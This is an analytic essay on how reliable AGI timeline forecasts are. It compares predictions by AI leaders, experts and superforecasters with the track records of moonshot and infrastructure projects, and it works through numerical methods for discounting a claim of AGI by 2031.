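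In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen thought it would need one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably matched them on its benchmark, as de Neufville reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

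### What company leaders promised

The leaders of AI companies have tended to make the opposite mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent claims by September 2026 and counted only one, the olympiad gold medal, as correct. One of the misses is Hinton's advice about radiologists. The other three come from company leaders:

- In 2024 Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
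- In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce.
- In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year.

The website chooses "the loudest public predictions", so its 20 percent hit rate is weak evidence of how accurate the typical forecast is. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, is a fairer sample because it publishes its forecasts and grades all of them a year later. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true fully and 13 partly.

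Amodei's claim is the most useful of the three because it has a number and a short deadline. He clearly missed the deadline if he meant all the world's programmers. In October 2025 he said the figure was already true inside Anthropic, so on a narrower reading he was about right. But the share of code that AI writes measures capability, not how much faster programmers finish their work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which experienced developers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools. By April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times faster at coding, though people are poor judges of this. METR's later measurements of other developers showed a speed-up of only 4 to 20 percent, which it believed was too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part.

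Altman's claim covered both a capability and an economic effect, and he hedged it with "may". General-purpose agents struggled to find users in 2025, but coding agents did much better. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning at a rate of $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its general release. If that counts as joining the workforce, Altman was roughly right about programming and wrong about most other office work.

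Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen, a stretch factor of 1 to 3. Todd has some stake in the result because he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he reports that his own numbers for 2026 were too low. His rule covers only short-term promises that have already come due, and it may not hold for AGI.

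Amodei's dates for very capable AI have also slipped. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, about 1.8 years away. In June 2026 Amodei still thought they needed another year or two. The remaining time had fallen by about 0.3 years in fifteen months, a slope of about −0.25, which is the same as Musk's for self-driving cars. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave 2028 as his central date for human-level AI in 2011 and again in 2023, a slope of −1, but his forecast can't be checked until 2028.

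Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that AGI by 2027 was plausible. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) leaves that claim open, because AI had become good at coding but had not shown that it could carry out research from start to finish on its own. Revenue was further behind, at about $60 billion by the most generous count the scorecard cites, compared with the annual AI revenue of about $100 billion that Aschenbrenner had sketched.

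### AI 2027 and its graders

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates coding and then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a median of 2028, and one of the contributors described the story in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Critics have nevertheless treated the title as a prediction.

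Its authors have graded it themselves. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which corresponds to a stretch factor of 1.5. The average hides large differences:

| Measure | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a coding benchmark, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
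| Leading company's annual revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The first row is a worse miss than it looks, because the score started at 72 percent and rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. The overall grade gives each category equal weight. Giving each prediction equal weight would have raised the pace to 75 or 84 percent.

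The lowest mark was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a co-author said this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. The speed-up had not necessarily grown more slowly than predicted. That is still an error, but multiplying the remaining time by 1.5 would be the wrong way to correct it.

By August the estimated pace was 70 to 90 percent, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The scenario's political forecasts had done worse. It had China merging its AI projects into a national effort by then, but nothing of the kind had happened. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's earlier essay *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), in which most of the technical forecasts held up but most of the political and cultural ones didn't.

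The group's 2025 model gave December 2028 as the median date for AI that outperforms the best human programmers. Eli Lifland, another co-author, discounted that result by moving his own forecast to 2030, to allow for problems the model left out. In August 2026 he said he was glad he had.

Three months later the case for his discount looked much weaker. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that these estimates put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect this large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. They all now expect that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI systems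 alone for its research than on the best human team working without AI.

This change of mind is a revised forecast, not a result. METR was also unsure of its estimate and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. But within one year, the same forecasters saw a discount look prudent and then excessive. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows similar shifts among other individual forecasters, whose dates mostly came closer in 2023 and 2024, moved away in 2025 and came closer again in early 2026.

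### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if this century |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if this century |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | 2028–2029 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

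All four rows are about capability. The first two come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey the institute ran in April and May. Its strict definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in each occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much. The panel estimated when most of its members would agree that AI had met this definition.

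The 2050 median assumes that the panel will agree on AGI before 2100, a condition people often omit when they quote it. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this condition would be met. If it is, the experts put the chance of AGI at 25 percent before 2039 and 75 percent before 2065. An overall chance of 50 percent corresponds to a conditional chance of 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5 percent, which falls about halfway between 2050 and 2065. The unconditional median is therefore about 2057. The overall chance of AGI by 2039 is roughly 80 percent × 25 percent, or 20 percent.

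The panel may still be underestimating near-term progress. METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete 80 percent of the time. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The AI Futures Project's dates depend on a different condition, that nobody deliberately slows the technology down. That has become less safe to assume. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that the companies think they may be close to automating AI research and asks for tools that would let governments slow it. Amodei called for a slower pace in September. If the companies do slow down and the 2027 date passes, the AI Futures Project will be able to argue, as fusion researchers have,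 that the condition for its forecast was not met.

People inside AI companies expect much more of AI than the public does. In surveys that Anthropic published in October as *The AI expectations gap*, 91 percent of the staff who responded thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how fast it would improve. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came a month later, but it didn't settle the question because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

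Forecasts of AI's effects on society have risen too. The institute's panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10. The panel's dates imply only a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, so at least some of the experts seem to think AI could change the world more than electricity did without first meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

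## What the cases show together: hit rates and delays

About half of the moonshots' deliverables arrived on time, but only a quarter of their downstream goals were met on time. The table below lists one deliverable from each programme. Dated downstream goals are scarcer, so it includes several from cancer and genome research. It omits goals not yet due, the Mars dates that Nixon never adopted, forecasts by individual AI researchers such as Simon, and the American Cancer Society's goal for 2015, which was more a challenge to the nation than a forecast.

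| Promise | Made | Due | Kind | Funding condition met? | Outcome | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion demonstration plant | 1976 | 1998 | Deliverable | No | Not built | At least 2.3 |
| Laser fusion breakeven | 1975 | 1978 | Deliverable | Largely | 2022 | About 16 |
| ITER's first plasma | 2006 | 2016 | Deliverable | Yes | Not yet | At least 2.0 |
| Simulated human brain | 2013 | 2023 | Deliverable | Partly | Not built | At least 1.2 |
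| Human genome sequence | 1990 | 2005 | Deliverable | Yes | 2003 | 0.8 |
| Atomic bomb | 1942 | June 1945 | Deliverable | Yes | July 1945 | 1.0 |
| Moon landing | 1961 | 1969 | Deliverable | Yes | 1969 | 0.95 |
| Return to the Moon (Artemis) | 2019 | 2024 | Deliverable | Unclear | Not yet | At least 1.3 |
| Covid-19 vaccine | 2020 | 2021 | Deliverable | Yes | 2020 | 0.6 |
| Fifth Generation inference machines | 1982 | 1992 | Deliverable | Yes | 1992 | 1.0 |
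| Useful electricity from fusion | 1955 | 1975 | Downstream | None stated | Not yet | At least 3.6 |
| Cancer conquered | 1970 | 1976 | Downstream | Yes | Not yet | At least 9.3 |
| Cancer death rate half that of 1980 | Mid-1980s | 2000 | Downstream | Unclear | Fell 3–4% | At least 2.6 |
| No more suffering and death from cancer | 2003 | 2015 | Downstream | Unclear | Not yet | At least 1.9 |
| Death rates from selected cancers down 10–15% | About 2010 | 2020 | Downstream | Unclear | Broadly met | At most 1.0 |
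| Tests for inherited disease risk on offer | 2000 | 2010 | Downstream | None stated | On sale, mostly weak | At most 1.0 |
| Treatment of disease transformed | 2000 | 2015–2020 | Downstream | None stated | Not yet | At least 1.3 |
| Computers that converse, translate and interpret pictures | 1982 | 1992 | Downstream | Yes | About 2023 | About 4 |

If we count the bomb as a hit despite its two-week delay, five of the ten deliverables were hits, as were two of the eight downstream goals. Both downstream hits were easy because the cancer target roughly matched the existing trend and Collins had not specified how well the genetic tests would predict.

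Five of the seven deliverables that received all or most of their funding were on time, compared with none of the other three. But sponsors are more willing to keep paying for work that is going well, so steady funding is partly a result of progress. The comparison therefore doesn't show that more money would have made the other three on time.

Half of the rows are censored cases, meaning goals that remain unmet, and leaving them out would make the projects look on time overall. Among the goals people eventually met, the median stretch factor is about 1.0 for both deliverables and downstream goals. Including the unmet goals at their lower bounds raises the median to at least 1.1 for deliverables and at least 2.2 for downstream goals.

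### What eighteen promises can't settle

Suppose that before looking at any cases, we think every hit rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. After *k* hits in *n* cases, the best estimate of the hit rate is

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

For two hits in eight, this gives 3 ÷ 10, or 30 percent. The same assumption gives a range with a 90 percent chance of containing the true rate.

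| Cases | Hits | Estimated hit rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliverables | 5 of 10 | 50% | 27–73% |
| Downstream goals | 2 of 8 | 30% | 10–55% |
| Downstream goals, with a stricter genetics promise | 1 of 8 | 20% | 4–43% |

The last row replaces Collins's promise that tests would be on offer by 2010 with his promise a year later that genetic prediction would reach the medical mainstream in about a decade. That one change moves the estimate by ten points. The first two intervals also overlap a good deal. On these numbers, there is about an 84 percent chance that deliverables really have the higher hit rate, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

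Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because the calculation counts every row as independent evidence. All four cancer goals depended on progress against the same diseases, and Collins made both genome forecasts. If we count each of the four fields once, by its boldest downstream goal, there are no hits in four, and the estimate is 17 percent, with an interval from 1 to 45 percent.

These programmes are also not a random sample. People remember the Moon landing because it was a triumph and the Human Brain Project because it was a fiasco, but they tend to overlook programmes that finished slightly late and did some good. Adding a few more wartime successes would raise the 50 percent figure and adding more reactors would lower it, so the figure depends heavily on who compiled the list.

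### Sixteen thousand large projects

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues have built a database of more than 16,000 projects, from roads and dams to computer systems and the Olympic Games. Flyvbjerg and Gardner report that nearly 48 percent of big projects finish on budget, 8.5 percent finish on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent finish on budget, on time and with the expected benefits. Only about one in 17 of the projects that finished on budget and on time, then, also delivered the expected benefits. This is the same gap between deliverables and downstream goals that the cases show, in a much larger sample.

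The 0.5 percent figure makes the record look worse than it is, because a project has to pass three tests at once and a narrow miss on any of them counts as failure. It also doesn't measure the size of the delays, which for many projects are modest compared with fusion's. *Big is Fragile* (2016) reports that eight in ten large dams finished late. The average overrun was 44 percent and the median was 27 percent, which are stretch factors of about 1.4 and 1.3.

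*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares final costs with estimates for 11,011 of the projects, adjusting for inflation. It measures cost overruns rather than delays, but the results show how much the choice of reference class matters.

| Type of project | Average cost ÷ estimate | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1.01 | 2% |
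| Roads | 1.15 | 10% |
| Aerospace | 1.60 | 42% |
| Information technology | 1.73 | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 2.20 | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 3.33 | 52% |

The average IT project cost 73 percent more than estimated, but fewer than one in five went over budget by more than 50 percent. A few very large overruns raised the average. Someone who multiplied every IT budget by 1.73 would greatly overestimate the cost of most projects and still underestimate the cost of the worst ones.

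Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou explain the ranking by how far builders can repeat one standard part. A solar farm repeats the same cell many times, whereas most nuclear plants are one-off designs. Their explanation also fits the moonshots fairly well, though they did not test it on those projects. Sequencing laboratories repeated one procedure millions of times, while ITER's engineers are building a machine unlike any before it. Apollo is harder to explain this way, because its spacecraft were not standard designs.

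The true record is probably somewhat worse than the database suggests. It includes only well-documented projects, and organisations that keep good records tend to be better managed. It also measures overruns from the final decision to invest, by which time planners have usually found many of the problems.

That starting point makes a large difference. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) followed 292 Swedish transport investments, including unfinished ones, from their first appearance in a national plan. Estimates rose by 28 percent on average between early and late planning, but final costs were only about 7 percent above the estimate at the go-ahead. Most projects changed little, and a minority became much more expensive. Moonshot leaders often announce a date while they are still seeking approval, so the larger errors from early planning are the better comparison.

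### How well people forecast inventions

Roads and dams use existing technology. Several researchers have checked old forecasts of new technology, and their results look contradictory.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful if the actual wait was within 30 percent of the predicted wait, a stretch factor between 0.7 and 1.3. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would pass if the technology arrived between 2014 and 2026. About 38 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14 percent of longer ones did.

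Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found much higher accuracy. They took 81 forecasts about the year 2020 from books (including one novel), articles and reports of the 1990s, and had ten senior US Army scientists score each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76.

Much of the gap between 14 and 76 percent probably comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology existed by 2020, so a forecast could count as correct even if the technology arrived twenty years early. Fye and colleagues would have marked that forecast wrong. They would also have marked Fauci's vaccine forecast wrong, because the vaccine came sooner than he predicted. Kott and Perconti accepted a tested prototype anywhere in the world, even if no army used it. They left out forecasts too vague to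 judge and did not count technologies that nobody had predicted.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to learn from studies like these and concluded that we can learn very little from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, and whether they were right depends on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so we can't tell whether someone who was right half the time had claimed 50 percent confidence, which would be a good result, or 90 percent, which would be a poor one. Without a simple method to compare against, we also can't tell whether a 76 percent hit rate reflects skill or easy questions. Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random baseline that Fye and colleagues used, and a follow-up study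 he commissioned from a member of their team ran into similar problems.

His objections rule out taking 14 or 76 percent as the base rate for a new technology. They do less damage to comparisons made within a single study, where the same people applied the same rules to every forecast. On that footing, forecasts about computing and information have repeatedly done better than others:

- Kott and Perconti's experts gave an average of 0.87 to forecasts about sensing, communication and computing, and 0.65 to those about weapons, vehicles and armour.
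- *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports on a panel that judged a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half were good and timely, but in computers and communication about 80 percent were.
- Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate, and could not explain why from their data.

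A plausible reason is that computing power was already getting steadily cheaper by 1967, so forecasters could extend a trend.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters overestimated the wait about as often as they underestimated it. If so, pushing every technology forecast later would do as much harm as good. The moonshots' errors were much more lopsided, perhaps because their dates came from people promoting a project. We can measure a forecast's exact error only once the event has happened. If the comparison left out forecasts of things that never arrived, it would make the forecasters' errors look more balanced than they were.

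In clean energy, experts have recently been too cautious. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared past cost forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. The forecasts came either from experts or from simple formulas that assume costs fall by a steady percentage each year or each time total production doubles. Both methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies, but the experts' median forecasts were further off, and the actual cost fell outside their stated range much more often.

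Meng and colleagues think the cause was probably a change across the whole energy sector, as government policies and growing markets drove costs down faster than before. The six technologies are therefore closer to one surprise than to six independent ones. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports the researchers' caution that they studied one period and a set of correlated technologies. Still, a forecaster who had learned from fusion to distrust energy optimists would have been badly wrong about energy costs.

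### Why promised dates are early

Honest optimism affects even people who gain nothing from predicting an early date. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, describe psychology students, with no investors to impress, who predicted when they would finish their theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, for a stretch factor of 1.7.

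If optimism is the main cause, forecasts should improve when people do similar work often and learn the results quickly. Chemical companies do forecast ordinary plants more accurately than plants using new processes. In a RAND study of 44 new-process plants, construction cost more than twice the initial estimate, and about half the plants were producing less than 75 percent of their intended output a year after opening. Moonshots resemble these plants because people rarely get to repeat the same project.

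If people instead choose early dates to win money, the errors should be largest where projects compete for it. Comparing rail with road projects is a rough test, because rail promoters typically compete for grants, while road agencies usually receive a block of money to divide up themselves. Cost overruns were about twice as large for rail as for road. In a study of 234 projects, deliberately slanted forecasts were a stated main cause of wrong traffic figures for a quarter of the rail projects and none of the road projects. But road builders also get more practice, so the comparison can't fully separate dishonesty from inexperience.

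The Sydney Opera House cost about 15 times its published budget, probably because of both political understatement and honest error. The architect's son says politicians announced a budget one eighth the size of the real one to get the building approved. By his account, which favours his father, politics explains a factor of eight and honest error a factor of about two.

Promised dates can also be too early even when every forecaster is honest and their estimates are right on average. Suppose five teams offer to do a job that will take ten years, and they estimate 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 years, which average to ten. A sponsor who picks the fastest offer gets a promise of six years and a stretch factor of 1.7. If only the three middle teams competed, the winner would promise eight years and the stretch factor would be 1.25.

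Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, prove a general version of this for the value of projects. Whenever sponsors choose partly by uncertain forecasts, the chosen projects will on average be worth less than forecast, even if the forecasts for all the candidates were unbiased. The shortfall grows as selection gets stricter. This undermines Flyvbjerg's argument that honest errors would scatter around zero, because we see only the projects that were chosen. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that some promoters deceive, but argue that a pattern of overruns can't prove it.

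If selection is at work, the losing teams should have been too pessimistic on average, but this is hard to check because nobody builds their projects. Public forecasts of AI offer a partial test, since surveys also reach people who would never have volunteered a date. AI Impacts found that volunteered dates were ten years earlier than surveyed ones, which fits selection well, though people may also make bolder forecasts in public.

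The moonshots don't show which explanation matters most. Markram's project had to win a European competition, so all three could apply to it. Fauci was not bidding for a contract, and Webb added two years to NASA's estimate. The genome project is the hardest to explain, because its planners were asking for $3 billion to do something nobody had done before, yet they finished two years early.

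## Ways to turn the record into a discount, with worked numbers

Suppose the head of an AI company says on 31 December 2026 that there is a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2031. A forecaster who distrusts the claim can correct it in at least five ways, and reasonable inputs give answers from about 1 percent to more than 25 percent. The answer depends mostly on how much the forecaster thinks the speaker knows.

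### Seventy failed years

The most sceptical approach is to ignore the speaker. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how many researchers and how much computing power have gone into AI, and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson defines AGI in the usual way but adds that it must cost no more than a human doing the same work.

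He treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. His best guess at that chance before any research begins is the first-trial probability, 1/X. He sets how firmly to hold the guess with virtual successes, which are imaginary results from before the research started. With one virtual success, he begins as if he had already seen X trials, one of which worked. Each real failure adds a trial, so after *n* failures the chance of AGI in the next year is 1 ÷ (X + n).

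The chance that the next year fails is then (X + n − 1) ÷ (X + n). The chance that the following year fails too is (X + n) ÷ (X + n + 1), and so on. When we multiply *m* of these fractions together, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of *m* more failures is (X + n − 1) ÷ (X + n + m − 1). Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of AGI within *m* years:

P = m ÷ (X − 1 + n + m)

There were 70 failed years from 1957 to 2026, and the claim covers the next five.

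| First-trial probability | Chance in 2027 alone | Chance by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.4% | 6.6% |
| 1/50 | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The top row uses the same uniform prior that gave an estimated hit rate of 30 percent for downstream goals, based on two hits in eight. For AGI, it implies that the Dartmouth researchers had a 50 percent chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Ambitious projects almost never go that well, so Davidson wanted a lower starting probability.

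To choose a value for X, where 1/X is the chance of success in the first year, Davidson listed 11 past advances in a supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*. Chemists took 82 years to get from Lavoisier's definition of an element to the periodic table. Steam engines took 148 years from the first commercial model to supply 80 percent of American power. Physicists went from not knowing about the strong nuclear force to building an atomic bomb in only 15 years. The 11 advances took 78 years on average. With one virtual success, the chance of success reaches 50 percent after X − 1 years, so this average suggests an X between 50 and 100. Davidson took 50 as his optimistic value.

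However, everything on the list succeeded, and fusion power isn't on it. Davidson divided the first-trial probability by three to correct for this selection bias. He also thought that AGI might be harder than the items on the list, and that fields may do better when they explore freely than when they pursue a goal set in advance. He settled on 1/300, which gives a 25 percent chance of AGI in the first hundred years. The factor of three is a judgement, because a measured correction would need a list of everything scientific fields have set out to do, including the failures.

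He also looked at other reference classes. For example, mathematicians solve notable conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. This was his best data, but he trusted it least because proving a conjecture may have little in common with building AGI. He called all his arguments for X "fairly weak". Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an otherwise clear guide to the method, mistakenly gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4 percent. His best guess was 0.33 percent, which implies a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

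Under the formula, the 70 failures matter little to someone who expected AGI to be hard. If X is 300, they lower the chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370. If X is 50, they lower it from 1/50 to 1/120. The fact that people have been trying since 1956 is therefore a weak argument for a very low probability, and anyone who arrives at 1 percent must have thought AGI was far off from the start. Using fewer virtual successes makes each failure count for more. With half a virtual success, the two main figures fall from 4.0 to 2.6 percent and from 1.3 to 1.1 percent.

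### Counting researchers and computers

Calendar years may be the wrong thing to count, because AI research has grown unusually fast. Davidson therefore tried two other kinds of trial. One is a 1 percent increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done. The other is a 1 percent increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. These were his results in 2021 for AGI by 2036:

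| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 25% |

He gave the three equal weight and set aside 10 percent for the possibility that AGI can't be built. His final estimate was 8 percent, with a range of 1 to 18 percent.

In the researcher version, each year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years, because AI papers grew by about 11 percent a year while American research as a whole grew by about 4.3 percent. For the invented claim, this raises the chance of AGI by 2031 from 4.0 to 5.3 percent if X is 50, and from 1.3 to 2.6 percent if X is 300. Steady growth at any rate can't raise the chance above 5 ÷ 75, or 6.7 percent, because it adds failed trials in the past as well as new trials in the future.

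The estimate goes higher only if growth speeds up, as it did for computing power in the years before the report, or if the count of failures starts later. Davidson considered starting the count in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain became affordable. That leaves 26 failed years and gives 6.3 percent with X at 50. His highest estimate for 2036, 28 percent, combined a late start with a high first-trial probability and rapid growth in computing power.

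Davidson also calculated that his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0 to 4.6 percent if AGI had not arrived by 2025, so 4 percent by 2031 is, if anything, too high by his method. But the method leaves out everything researchers have learned about how well AI works, including what chatbots can do, and Davidson offered it only as a starting point for people who have that information.

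### Stretching the date

A forecaster can instead start from the speaker's date and assume that it is wrong by about as much as earlier dates were. The claim gives a median wait of five years but no range around it. A lognormal distribution is a convenient assumption, in which the wait is as likely to be less than half the median as more than double it. A number called sigma sets the spread. With sigma at 0.7, the wait has about a two-in-three chance of falling between 2.5 and 10 years.

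The stretch factor is uncertain as well, so it gets its own lognormal distribution, here with a median of 2 and the same sigma. This is close to the median of at least 2.2 for the moonshots' downstream goals. When we multiply two independent lognormal quantities, their medians multiply, and the new sigma is √(0.7² + 0.7²), or 0.99. The corrected median wait is ten years, which moves AGI to the end of 2036. The chance that it still arrives within five years is

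P = Φ(ln(5 ÷ 10) ÷ 0.99) = Φ(−0.70) ≈ 24%

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Someone who simply doubled every wait, as if the factor were exactly 2, would get only 16 percent. Admitting uncertainty about the discount makes an on-time arrival more likely.

The result depends heavily on which past forecasts supply the factor:

| Median stretch factor | Similar past cases | Median date | Chance by the end of 2031 |
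|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | AI milestones that came early | Mid-2029 | 76% |
| 1.1 | Moonshot deliverables, at least | Mid-2032 | 46% |
| 2 | Downstream goals, roughly | End of 2036 | 24% |
| 4 | The curriculum team; computer chess | End of 2046 | 8% |

Anyone who uses this method has to choose a row, and that choice matters more than anything in the formula. The method also assumes that AGI will arrive eventually. If there is a one-in-five chance that it never does, the 24 percent falls to 19 percent.

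### Splitting the difference

Someone who can't decide between the speaker's 50 percent and Davidson's 4 percent might average them and get 27 percent. This is the formula that Kahneman and Tversky proposed for book sales, with ρ at 0.5:

4% + 0.5 × (50% − 4%) = 27%

It makes sense if one of the two must have the right approach and there is an even chance that it is the speaker.

The alternative is to average the odds on a logarithmic scale. A probability of 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, and 4 percent is odds of 1 to 24. Their average on this scale is 1 to √24, or about 1 to 4.9, which is a probability of 17 percent.

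The two averages behave differently when one forecaster is very confident. Lowering the prior from 4 to 1.3 percent reduces the ordinary average only from 27 to 26 percent, but it reduces the log-odds average from 17 to 10 percent. The ordinary average barely distinguishes "unlikely" from "very unlikely", while the log-odds average gives more influence to a forecaster who sounds sure. Davidson's X could easily be wrong by a factor of three, so the gap between 4 and 1.3 percent shouldn't change the result much.

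The equal weights are also arbitrary. Giving the speaker a quarter of the weight produces 16 percent with ordinary averaging and 8 percent when averaging log-odds. A forecaster would need to know how well similar speakers had done to choose the weight properly, and averaging doesn't provide that information.

### Would the speaker have said it anyway?

Bayes' rule deals with the speaker's reliability directly. Suppose that company leaders would make this claim in 90 percent of the worlds where AGI does arrive by 2031, and in 60 percent of the worlds where it doesn't. Starting from 4 percent, the chance that the claim comes true is

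(0.04 × 0.9) ÷ (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.6) ≈ 5.9%

The claim is only 1.5 times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't, so it raises the odds from 1:24 to 1:16. A leader who needs investors would probably sound hopeful either way. For example, Elon Musk said four years in a row that self-driving cars were a year away, and his predictions were almost no help in judging when they would arrive.

The same claim can be much stronger evidence when it comes from an outside forecaster. If the forecaster would make it in 40 percent of the worlds where it is true and only 10 percent of those where it is false, the chance that it is true rises from 4 to 14 percent. Five company leaders whose claims each multiplied the odds by 1.5 would together raise the chance from 4 to 24 percent, but only if they had reached their views independently. If they read the same research and compete for the same investors,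 their claims together count as closer to one independent claim than to five.

This method's weakness is that someone has to make up the 90 and the 60. Histories of moonshots can't provide those numbers, because these histories record promises and rarely include the leaders who could have made one but kept quiet. A list of everyone who ran an AI laboratory in a given year, with what each said, would be more useful than another list of broken promises.

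### Multiplying the steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who compiled the list of self-driving forecasts, based their estimate on the details of the problem instead. They broke transformative AGI by 2043 into ten necessary steps, estimated the chance of each one given that the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied. They gave 60 percent to the invention of suitable algorithms, 40 percent to training them fast enough and 16 percent to running them for less than $25 an hour. Multiplied together, those three come to 3.8 percent. The other seven, which include building enough chips and avoiding disruption by war, average about 72 percent each, and the product of all ten is 0.4 percent.

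For the invented claim, suppose AGI by 2031 needs five steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success. The chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. With ten such steps, it would be about 3 percent. To defend the speaker's 50 percent, someone would need to give each of the five steps about an 87 percent chance.

The chances of the steps are unlikely to be independent, since the same conditions could help all of them. Suppose there is an even chance that progress is generally fast, in which case each step has a 90 percent chance, or slow, in which case each has 50 percent. Every step still has a 70 percent chance when considered alone. But the chance that all five succeed is

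½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.5⁵ ≈ 31%

which is nearly double the first answer. Each success is a sign that progress is fast, so the correct chances for the five steps in order are 70, 76, 81, 84 and 87 percent. People find it hard to raise their estimates this far for events they haven't seen. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), stresses that anyone judging a late stage must imagine a world where all the earlier ones went through.

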